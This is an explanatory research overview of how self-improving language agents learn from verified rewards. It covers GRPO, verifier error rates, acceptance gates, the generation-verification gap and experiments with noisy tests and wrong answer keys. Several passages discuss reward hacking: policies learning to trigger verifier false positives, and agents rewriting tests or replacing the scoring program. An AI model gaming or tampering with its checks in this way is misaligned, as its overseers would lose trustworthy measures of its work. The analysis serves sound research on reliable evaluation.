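# Do self-improving language agents need reliable rewards and executable tasks?

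## How an agent learns from its own attempts

A language agent is a language model that completes a task over several steps using tools or software. For example, it might read some files, run a command, look at the output and then edit a line of code. A self-improving language agent gets better at such tasks by learning from records of its own attempts. It tries a task many times, a score separates the successful attempts from the failures, and an update makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers therefore do not have to write example solutions, but everything the agent learns depends on the score. If the score counts some failures as successes, the update will make those failures more likely too.

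In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early version for reasoning problems. A model wrote out its reasoning for many questions, and they fine-tuned it on the reasoning that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. Much current work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program, such as an answer checker or a set of unit tests, scores each attempt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Researchers disagree about how accurate the scores have to be and whether a program has to produce them.

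### One round of training

The policy is the model being trained, which chooses the agent's next action. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, from what the agent first saw to how the attempt ended. The verifier is whatever determines whether the attempt succeeded. An executable task suite is a family of tasks that comes with a runnable environment and a checking program.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained an open model to fix software faults. In each round, the training program draws 16 tasks, each a code repository with an issue to resolve. The model attempts each task 64 times, which gives 1,024 trajectories. In every attempt it can search the repository, edit files and run tests, for up to 200 turns. The program then compiles the resulting code, runs unit tests on it and turns the outcome into a reward. After all the attempts,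 it makes a single update to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The updated model makes the next 1,024 attempts, so the trajectories always come from the current version of the model.

The 64 attempts at one task differ because the model samples each word from a probability distribution. Training depends on this variation because if every attempt were the same, none would be better than the others.

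Verifiers can take very different forms, even within one project. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model to follow instructions, a program checked properties such as whether a response stayed under 200 words. For one stage of code repair, they had another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, grade the repairs because most tasks lacked a runnable environment. For general conversation, a language model compared pairs of responses and scored them for helpfulness.

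### From scores to an update

The rule that turns these rewards into an update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. The result is the attempt's advantage:

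A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes an attempt's words and actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a task, and each earns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. If two pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, dividing by eight, is 0.433. Each pass then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.58. The table adds cases in which the verifier makes a mistake.

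| Eight attempts at one task | Advantage of an accepted attempt | Advantage of a rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Two right attempts, both accepted | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| The same, but a third, wrong attempt is also accepted | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Two right attempts, one of them rejected | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| No right attempt, one wrong attempt accepted | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| All accepted, or all rejected | 0 | 0 |

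A wrong attempt that the verifier accepts is a false positive. In the second row, one false positive moves from −0.58 to +1.29, and the values for the two right attempts fall by about a quarter, because the formula treats all three accepted attempts the same. A right attempt that the verifier rejects, as in the third row, is a false negative. Its value drops from +1.73 to −0.38, so the update makes a correct solution slightly less likely, though the value for the other correct solution rises.

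The fourth row is the worrying case. An accurate verifier would score all eight failures zero, so the policy would learn nothing from the task. With one false positive, training reinforces only a failed attempt. That attempt gets a large weight because the advantage of a pass grows as passes become rarer. Gupta and Joshi describe GRPO as amplifying whatever the verifier accepts. In a group of 64, like NVIDIA's, a lone accepted attempt gets an advantage of +7.94. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which would reduce that advantage to +0.98.

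Groups with uniform scores waste computing time, so developers try to avoid them. Before the software stage, Yang and colleagues had an intermediate version of the model attempt each task 16 times. They removed every task it solved all 16 times and a random 90% of the tasks it never solved. Tasks are useful when the current policy solves them only some of the time, so an improving agent eventually stops learning from a fixed set.

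In its basic form, GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same advantage. An attempt of 200 turns may contain a dead end, a lucky guess and one good idea, and GRPO makes them all more likely or all less likely. Training can separate the good steps from the rest only by averaging over many attempts. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step separately and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end after it. This gives more detailed feedback but requires a way to judge unfinished work.

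The full objective in *DeepSeekMath* limits how far a batch of attempts can move the probabilities of individual tokens and penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Yang and colleagues removed the drift penalty for the software stage and made one update per batch, so the limit never applied. The remaining objective changes the log-probability of each token in proportion to the advantage of the attempt it belongs to.

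### Weights and scaffold

GRPO changes the model's weights, but the scaffold around the model can change without any training. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control code. The agent's behaviour depends on both. For example, an agent could come to run the tests before submitting a repair because thousands of rewarded attempts changed its weights, or because one line in its prompt tells it to.

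In a scaffold update, a language model reads past trajectories and proposes a new instruction, memory entry or piece of code. The loop then tries the edited agent on some tasks and either keeps or drops the edit. Ren and colleagues describe these updates as faster, easier to reverse and more dependent on context than weight updates, which they say cost more and produce stable changes across many tasks.

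These loops also use scores differently. In weight training, each of a great many scores changes the weights slightly, so an isolated scoring error matters little, but errors that recur whenever the policy does a certain thing add up. A scaffold loop typically makes a few yes-or-no decisions about edits, each based on a limited set of test tasks, so one unlucky measurement can cause it to accept a bad edit that carries over into every later round.

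### Three jobs of evaluation

Evaluation has three uses in these loops, which discussions of self-improvement often conflate. It supplies the training reward, determines whether an update is kept (an acceptance test), and measures whether the agent has improved. The third use requires held-out evaluation, on tasks that were not used in training or in choosing among updates.

In the software stage of NVIDIA's project, Yang and colleagues used unit tests on the training tasks to supply the reward. Gradient training applies every update to the weights without an acceptance test, but choosing among saved versions of the model serves much the same purpose. The team chose the versions to be used as teachers in a separate stage by their validation scores, and measured the result on public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the finished model scored 50.2, compared with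 38.8 for another NVIDIA model trained from the same base.

An acceptance test can accept changes that don't help even when the verifier never errs, because scores from a finite test are noisy. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) consider a loop that tries 99 changes that make no difference and keeps each one that beats the current best score. If the noise is independent across candidates, the loop accepts 4.2 changes on average, and the recorded score ends about 2.5 standard deviations of noise above where it began. If that standard deviation is two points, the score appears to improve by five points, but a fresh test would show no improvement on average. Real loops reuse the same tasks, which makes the noise correlated, so the calculation is a reference point and does not bound what a real loop will do.

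Experiments suggest that the problem is large in practice. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, divide a scaffold loop into a solver that does the tasks, a proposer that suggests changes and a gate that accepts or rejects them. They ran such a loop with two language models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. The usual gate accepts whichever version scores higher, and 45.59% of the updates it accepted were worse than what they replaced. Their own gate starts with an error budget, allots part of it to each round and accepts an update only when the evidence passes the threshold set by that allotment. With this gate, the figure fell to 2.78%. It also produced the highest average gain of the gates they compared, 24.84 percentage points, so it did not avoid errors simply by rejecting every update.

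An edit can raise an agent's average score even though it makes the agent fail tasks it used to solve, for example by fixing five tasks and breaking three. *SAGE* (2026) describes a check that compares the old and new agent task by task, counts losses more heavily than wins, and keeps the old version when the difference is unclear.

A test's role as a measurement is the easiest to compromise, because any test that guides a choice is no longer an independent measurement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes how a search that repeatedly uses one benchmark becomes tuned to it. In the worst case, as Moser and Frolov (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, a chain of accepted updates can raise the measured score in every round while the true score falls. Chen and colleagues report an actual case from robotics, where changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their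 tests but the robot never succeeded at the target task.

Many studies use the same tasks for selection and for reporting results. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that 60% reported results on tasks that were not used for any selection. A language model did most of the initial coding, and the share was 45% in a random subsample that human readers checked, so the true share may be lower than 60%.

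A sound measurement needs a suitable grader as well as fresh tasks. If the judge that guided training also grades the final test, it will miss the same faults again, including any the agent learned to get past it. Chen and colleagues therefore ask that the final grader not share the systematic errors of the judge used in development. A grader from a different model family does not guarantee this, because judges from different families can share a bias.

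### Where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and locate the errors at four points in the loop.

A checker that compares responses with an answer key can be no more reliable than the key, which may be wrong or incomplete. In HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions are wrong.

Errors also arise when software extracts the final answer from a long response and puts it into a standard form. Most of these errors mark correct answers as wrong. For example, a program that compares strings will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. The choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

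The checker can be faulty, whether it is a comparison rule, a test suite or a language model acting as judge. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that accepts answers that are off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. Unit tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. Language models used as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers, though some reject too many correct ones.

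Finally, an agent that can edit files and run commands may be able to rewrite the tests or replace the program that scores it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes this tampering, which interferes with the measurement, from exploiting a flawed score, which takes advantage of a gap between the score and the goal. Some systems are designed to change their own evaluator, rubric or tests. Chen and colleagues found this in 14 of the 90 studies they examined, and 8 of those 14 report no fixed outside reference to govern the changes.

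A false positive from any of these points becomes an exploitable error if the policy can learn to trigger it. Under GRPO, an attempt that triggers the error by chance receives a positive advantage, which makes similar attempts more common in the next round. This can happen without any intention on the agent's part. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy gains reward without doing the intended task.

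### Four answers

People who build or study these loops give four answers to the question of what the score must rest on.

One view is that self-improving agents need an outside check. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that every self-improvement loop uses some signal in place of human judgment, and that the quality of this signal limits how much the loop can improve the agent. Supporters of this view can point to EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues recount that it depended heavily on its user to interpret results and remove bad rules.

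Others argue that the model's own signals are enough. The reward can come from the model's confidence or from agreement among its answers, with the majority answer used in place of an answer key. They think a single attempt understates what the model can do, and that training only has to make its better answers more frequent. Their case rests partly on the generation-verification gap, the idea that checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

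According to the third answer, agents can learn from the consequences of their actions or from learned judges. An action changes the environment, and the result gives the agent information even without an answer key. A judge model can score work against a written rubric, which extends training to fields such as medicine and open-ended writing, where few tasks have one correct answer that a program could check.

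Finally, agents can write their own tasks and checks, so that the supply of practice tasks grows as the agent improves. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems. In Absolute Zero, the model invents reasoning tasks and a code execution environment verifies them. R-Zero alternates between training a Challenger that produces problems and a Solver that works on them.

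## What the theory says about unreliable checks

Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts at a task and 30 of them are correct. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones will accept 27 correct attempts and 7 wrong ones, so about 79% of the attempts it accepts are correct. Fine-tuning on those attempts would train the policy on a much higher share of correct work than it usually produces, even though the verifier errs on one attempt in ten. A verifier that accepts 90% of both kinds will accept the same 27 correct attempts but also 63 wrong ones, so the share stays at 30%, because its verdicts carry no information about which attempts are correct.

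Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the general formula:

share right after filtering = Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

Here π is the share of attempts that are right before filtering, T is the share of right attempts that the verifier accepts, and F is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts (the false-positive rate). The filter multiplies the odds that an attempt is right by T/F. In the example, that ratio is 9, so odds of 30 to 70 become 270 to 70. The policy needs 1 / (Tπ + F(1 − π)) attempts on average for each one the verifier accepts, or about 2.9 in the example.

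### How errors scale the learning signal

Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected attempts, so the difference between T and F matters rather than their ratio. A right attempt earns an average reward of T and a wrong one earns F. Gupta and Joshi write the expected reward as F + J for a right attempt and F for a wrong one, where

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J equals T − F, because the false-negative rate is 1 − T. Every attempt gets F on average, and right attempts get J more. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels F, so only J separates right attempts from wrong ones. In the example, the mean reward is 0.34. Right attempts average 0.56 above it and wrong ones 0.24 below, a gap of 0.8, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier.

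The table applies both formulas to a policy that is right 30% of the time.

| Verifier accepts (right / wrong attempts) | J | Share right after filtering | Attempts needed per accepted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.80 | 79% | 2.9 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.08 | 79% | 29 |
| 10% / 0% | 0.10 | 100% | 33 |
| 90% / 90% | 0 | 30% | 1.1 |
| 40% / 60% | −0.20 | 22% | 1.9 |

A very strict verifier can therefore be an excellent filter and still give a weak reward signal. If it accepts 10% of correct attempts and no wrong ones, every attempt it accepts is correct, but J is only 0.1 because most correct attempts score the same as failures.

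GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which makes the average gap between right and wrong attempts J/σ. From this, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the probability of a wrong attempt, p, changes during training:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong attempts become rarer until they vanish. If J is zero, training has no direction and the policy only drifts with the luck of its samples. If J is negative, wrong attempts take over and accuracy collapses. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", because noise slows learning without changing where it ends. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

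The p²(1 − p)² term shows why developers favour tasks the policy solves only some of the time. With a perfect verifier, p falls about 12 times as fast on a task the policy solves half the time as on one it solves 5% of the time. The theory also predicts that when there are several correct ways to solve a task, the one the policy already favours tends to crowd out the rest.

A policy can learn at different speeds from two verifiers with the same J because σ differs. For example, J is 0.3 both for a strict verifier that accepts 30% of right attempts and no wrong ones, and for a lenient verifier that accepts every right attempt and 70% of wrong ones. When the policy is right 30% of the time, J/σ is 1.05 for the strict verifier and 0.74 for the lenient one. When the policy is right 90% of the time, J/σ is 0.68 for the strict verifier and 1.76 for the lenient one. By this formula, false positives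 slow learning more than false negatives do while the policy mostly fails, but less once it mostly succeeds.

The derivation assumes small updates and treats group averages as exact, which they aren't in a group of eight. It also treats each task separately, so J can be negative on individual tasks with faulty tests even when its average across a task suite is good. The "rate, not fate" claim also fails when training includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Then p settles at a level where the reward and the penalty balance, and a noisier reward leaves more errors at that level. The policy still ends up better than the reference model if J is positive, but worse if J is negative.

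When Rad and colleagues randomly flipped a code checker's verdicts, learning reversed below J = 0, but they stopped after two passes through the data, too early to test where noisy training ends up. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, giving two small models much more compute did not recover the accuracy lost to noise.

### Errors that depend on what the policy writes

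The theory assumes that the verifier errs at random on each attempt, with a probability that depends only on whether the attempt is right. Suppose that fine-tuning makes the policy reproduce the 34 accepted attempts in exactly the same proportions. If the verifier's mistakes are random, it will reject 90% of the wrong attempts in the next round, and the share of right ones among those it accepts will rise from 79% to 97%. But many verifiers are programs that always return the same verdict on the same attempt. If the seven wrong attempts passed because no test includes an empty list, they will pass again, and the share will stay at 79% however many rounds follow.

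Training can also lower J. Suppose the seven wrong attempts that pass all use a trick the verifier always accepts, while right attempts pass 90% of the time. J starts at 0.8 because most wrong attempts are ordinary failures. Training removes those failures, and accuracy rises. Eventually almost every remaining wrong attempt uses the trick, so the false-positive rate approaches 100% and J approaches 0.9 − 1, or −0.1. The verifier has not changed, but the policy's mistakes have, and each update now favours the trick over a right solution.

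The outcome depends on how often the trick passes compared with a right solution. If it passed half the time, J would approach 0.4 and the policy would still learn to solve the task. If it passed as often as right solutions do, J would approach zero and progress would stall. J can therefore describe the direction of training at one moment, but a value measured before training is a poor guide to how a run will end if the policy can learn to trigger the errors. Controlled experiments support this. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), J failed to predict whether a systematic error would delay learning, make it plateau or make it collapse. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), random noise only weakened the training signal, but policies learned to exploit verifiers that accepted too many wrong solutions.

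Error rates can also shift because the policy gets better and its mistakes become harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no answer key and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. J cannot exceed the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects, so its maximum fell from 0.68 to 0.17. The same verifier rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. These measurements compare fixed sets of answers, and nobody has yet tracked the change during a training run.

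### The limit from the error curve

Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no, and a developer chooses the score that counts as a pass. Raising this threshold reduces false positives but also rejects more correct attempts. The verifier's error curve, or ROC curve, plots T against F for every threshold. Dorner and colleagues prove that raising the threshold and making more attempts often stops improving accuracy before it reaches 100%.

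As the threshold rises, F approaches zero. If T approaches zero as well, the ratio T/F approaches the slope of the error curve at its strict end. With s for that slope, accuracy approaches

sπ / (sπ + 1 − π)

For a policy that is right 30% of the time, a slope of 9 limits accuracy to 79%, and a slope of 100 limits it to about 98%. Accuracy can reach 100% only if the verifier has a threshold that accepts some correct attempts and no wrong ones. The same limit applies to best-of-N, in which the policy makes N attempts and the verifier picks the one it scores highest.

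The limit is hard to predict. Results with a small budget of attempts depend on the lenient end of the curve, while results with a large budget depend on the strict end, and the shape of one end is hard to infer from the other. Dorner and colleagues show that any early results short of the limit are consistent with one verifier whose accuracy later rises to 100% and another whose accuracy later falls to zero. Even if the curve has the usual concave shape, early gains could stop at once or continue until accuracy reaches 100%.

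The researchers tested the formulas on mathematics questions, using Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and verifiers. For individual questions, error curves estimated from 1,000 scored responses predicted accuracy closely. Across the full GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, a verifier with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion when the budget was small, and a gap appeared only as the budget grew.

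These results concern choosing among the outputs of a fixed model, but Dorner and colleagues also connect them to training. They analyse reinforcement learning with an accept-or-reject reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best possible policy becomes the original model filtered by the verifier. In the running example, this policy would be right 79% of the time, whereas the theory of Rad and colleagues gives 100% for the same error rates. The results differ because Rad and colleagues make the coin-flip assumption. Dorner and colleagues use a verifier that always gives the same attempt the same score, so a wrong attempt that passes gets the same reward as a right one.

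Without any penalty, every policy whose attempts all pass gets the same reward, even one that writes only incorrect responses that the verifier accepts. The path of training then determines which of these policies emerges. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) holds an imperfect verifier fixed and derives a condition under which such errors make up a growing share of all accepted responses. A rising pass rate can hide this growth. We can't tell from this condition or the error-curve limit how often this trend occurs in real training runs.

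### The generation-verification gap

So far the verifier could be anything. If it is the model itself, the question becomes whether a model can judge its answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy after filtering by the verifier − accuracy before filtering

One of the paper's examples has five answers to a question about babysitting pay. Three are right, so accuracy is 60%. The model accepts two of the right answers and one wrong one, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. With yes-or-no verdicts on a single task, the gap is positive exactly when J is positive. The relative gap divides this gap by the room left for improvement, which is 40 points in the example, and comes to about 17%. It compares models more fairly, because a model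 that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point.

A positive gap makes improvement possible, but the model's answers must also vary in quality, and the update must make the model reproduce the filtered answers. If the update falls short of this, the guaranteed improvement shrinks by the size of the shortfall.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven families of Qwen, Llama and Yi models before any instruction training. Each model wrote 128 responses to every question and judged each response once, and the researchers measured true accuracy with an answer key. They tried several ways of judging, including the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a score from 1 to 10 after written reasoning, and a knockout tournament between responses.

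The smallest models had gaps of zero or below with nearly every method, even though they answered some questions correctly. With suitable methods, such as scoring after written reasoning, the relative gap rose steadily, roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing power used for pre-training. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The scores models gave their own answers were also generous, with 10 out of 10 the most common score for every model.

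Having models judge each other's answers separated the two skills. When Qwen-2 models scored answers by the probability they assigned to "Correct", the 72-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 24.91 points and of its own by 2.38. As a judge, the smaller model lowered the accuracy of the larger model's answers by 4.10 points. Better generators make mistakes that are harder to catch, so a judge that helps early in training may become useless or harmful later.

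The gap also depends on the task. On factual trivia, it stayed below one point for Qwen-2 models of every size, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On Sudoku, only the largest Qwen-2 model gained from checking its own grids, by 17 points from a starting accuracy of 8.8%. Checking a filled grid is far easier than filling one, but the smaller models still couldn't do it reliably, so a task that is easy to verify in principle may be hard for a particular model to verify.

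When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on their own filtered answers to GSM8K problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for every model size. Single attempts became more accurate, but the 7-billion-parameter model became less likely to get at least one right answer when it made many attempts at a question. This suggests that training had removed rare correct answers along with the errors. Some of the first-round gain in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models came from learning the required answer format, so the rise in accuracy overstated how much their reasoning had improved.

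These measurements used models from 2024 and earlier, with one judgment per response, and don't establish a fixed limit for newer models. They also cover only loops that receive no new information. A loop that runs code or consults an answer key gets new evidence in every round and need not stop after three rounds.

### Where self-improvement stops

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, use the gap to model the whole training run. They compare the language model as a solver, which writes one response, with the same model as a verifier. The verifier writes several responses, discards those it scores poorly, and picks the one left that it gives the highest average probability per token. Training then teaches the solver to write the responses that the verifier picked.

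They measure both abilities by uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the response. Lower uncertainty counts as higher ability. With U for the solver's uncertainty, V for the verifier's and G for the gap U − V, the model is:

dU/dt = −α(kG − b)

dV/dt = −β(kG − b)

The constants α and β set how fast each improves, and k and b describe how strongly the gap drives the change. Sun and colleagues assume that the verifier starts ahead and that the solver improves faster, so α is larger than β. The gap then shrinks exponentially, quickly at first and then ever more slowly, and both uncertainties level off. The solver ends at:

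final U = starting U − α/(α − β) × (starting G − b/k)

For example, suppose the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.8, the solver improves twice as fast, and b is zero. Improvement stops when the solver catches up with the verifier at 0.6. If b/k is 0.05 instead, improvement stops when the gap narrows to 0.05, which leaves the solver at 0.70. For a given verifier, a larger initial gap leads to a better final solver because the verifier has more time to improve before the solver catches up.

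Sun and colleagues fitted these curves to ten rounds of training on small Phi and Llama models. For Phi-4-mini, an exponential curve explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty on two mathematics datasets with two methods of judging. Meanwhile, accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Many processes that slow down follow roughly exponential curves, and Sun and colleagues chose the equations to match the behaviour rather than deriving them from how networks learn. The constants come from the early rounds of a run, so a developer can use the equations to forecast where that run will level off, but not to predict before training how far a new model will get. Uncertainty is also a risky proxy for ability, because training reduces it directly and a model can become more certain of a wrong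 answer.

The model suggests that better verification would raise the limit, and that the timing of outside help matters little. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the verifier's picks with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. This raised the final accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on MATH from 49.2% to an average of 52.5%, but slightly lowered it on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3's answers were less accurate than Llama's own initial picks. Whether they added the answers early, late or evenly changed the results by about two points at most.

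### Removing the teacher

A self-improvement loop that starts with a trusted source of answers might eventually do without it. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026), that source is an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions without error. The paper distinguishes learning a correct solver from knowing that the solver is correct, so that the loop can stop using the oracle.

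Suppose an agent has to learn a rule that adds up some of the last three binary digits of a whole number and answers 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The agent knows this much, but not which digits the rule uses. The true rule uses the last two. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that uses only the third digit from the right gives the same three answers, but a different answer for the number 1. So an agent that had guessed the true rule would solve every case correctly and pass all three tests, but it would still have no grounds for removing the teacher, because the tests don't rule out the other rule.

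The question about 6 was wasted because its answer follows from the other two. Asking about 1 instead would have settled the rule for every number. Lu proves that if a rule of this kind depends on r independent features, r well-chosen questions are enough to settle it, and no deterministic method can guarantee success with fewer. The agent may rewrite its procedure for choosing questions as it goes, provided that a protected check rejects redundant questions.

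The guarantee also requires knowing that those features cover every possible input, and Lu shows that no general procedure can work this out from an arbitrary program. For example, a feature could be 1 for the number n if some other computation finishes within n steps, and 0 otherwise. Whether the feature ever changes depends on whether that computation ever finishes. This is Turing's halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. An agent can't get around this with tests derived only from what it already knows, because such tests can't supply a missing distinguishing fact.

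The impossibility result applies only to methods that must work for every program. Many particular task families have a simple proof of coverage, as the three-digit example does. The result is also about being certain of every input when the teacher never errs. Most developers would settle for a low error rate, and the result doesn't limit how good an agent can become in practice.

Lu's simulations show that the two standards can give very different results. In one setting, 99% of inputs came from a restricted set and the rest could be anything. A statistical test that allowed an error rate of up to 2% removed the teacher in 91% of trials, and the error rate never exceeded that limit. A rule that required proof from the same kind of random inputs removed the teacher in only 5% of trials, because the rare inputs hardly ever appeared. A third rule removed the teacher once the solver's predictions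 stopped changing. When 10% of inputs could be anything, this rule left an error rate above 2% in 193 of 600 trials.

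## Training experiments with faulty tests and answer checkers

The theory makes different predictions for random errors and errors that a policy can learn to trigger. To test these predictions, researchers train a policy against a check with a known fault and measure its true success with an oracle, a more trusted reference. Most also train a second copy of the model against a correct check, and the difference between the two runs shows how much the fault reduced true success.

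### Random errors

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, using a program that compared each answer with a key. Each time a problem came up, there was a fixed chance that they would reverse the rewards for all attempts at it, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With a 40% chance of reversal, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak of 75.9% with correct rewards. With a 50% chance, the model failed to learn. These results match the theory, because J is 0.2 when the chance of reversal is 40% and zero when it is 50%.

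Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance in code. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems from MBPP, each with three unit tests, and evaluated it on 90 others. With correct training rewards, its average reward on the evaluation problems rose from 0.487 to 0.890. When they reversed the test results for whole groups of attempts up to 20% of the time, the final score stayed within one point of 0.890. The loss was two points at 30%, and at 40% the best score fell by about eight. Each setting had only three to six runs, so the uncertainty is larger than the smaller gaps. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

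Training survives reversed groups because GRPO compares attempts only within a group. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At 20% noise, the policy still gets 60% of the usual signal, and that signal points in the right direction, but at 40% noise the policy gets only 20% of it.

Reversing individual attempts does more harm than reversing whole groups, because it changes which attempts look best within a group. At 10% noise, reversing individual attempts lowered the best score of Qwen3 8B from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891. GLM4 9B showed the same pattern. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, and reversed whole questions because they thought scattered errors would only slow training. Plesner and colleagues ran most of their comparisons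 only once or twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks at several values of J. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a correct checker. The formula for learning speed predicts this order for a policy that mostly fails. The runs were short, so the faulty checkers may have slowed learning rather than lowered the maximum score, but a developer with a fixed budget would get a weaker model either way.

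Some models and training setups lose far more. According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random flips, depending on the model, in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026). Those runs penalised drift from a reference model but left out GRPO's usual limit on how far an update can move the policy. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about six points. When Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that a run will succeed.

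Plesner and colleagues also tried a verifier that made its own errors, a language model that predicted, without running the code, whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the reward kept rising. Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, but a larger share of the outputs the smaller one accepted were wrong. They ran each setup once, but the result suggests that the tolerance for random errors does not extend to a verifier whose errors depend on what the policy writes.

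### Wrong answer keys

A mistake in an answer key produces the same error every time the question comes up, so it can't average out. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a particularly harmful case, in which the key's wrong answer is one the model tends to give.

Zhu and Kang began with mathematics problems that earlier researchers had labelled with supposedly incorrect answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They examined 20 of these labels and found that eight were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They then had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem and removed the problems whose labels matched one. This eliminated 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

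After training on these labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a copy trained on correct labels. On problems from two other competitions, the gaps were 8.5 and 10.0 points. The model trained on these labels did no better than a copy rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

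J is negative on a question with this kind of key, because every right answer fails and a popular wrong answer passes. The wrong answers were easy for the policy to produce, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels. Training also narrowed the range of problems it could solve. It beat the untrained model with one attempt per question, but scored up to 6.1 points lower with several attempts. Training with random whole numbers as labels was worse and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started.

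Zhu and Kang also measured how ordinary human mistakes in training data affect accuracy. They checked 600 training examples by hand from BIRD, a widely used dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. Then they trained five models, ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on the corrected ones. Training on the originals gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy on a test set that other people had corrected. This evidence is particularly strong because the errors arose naturally and the models were much larger than in most experiments of this kind.

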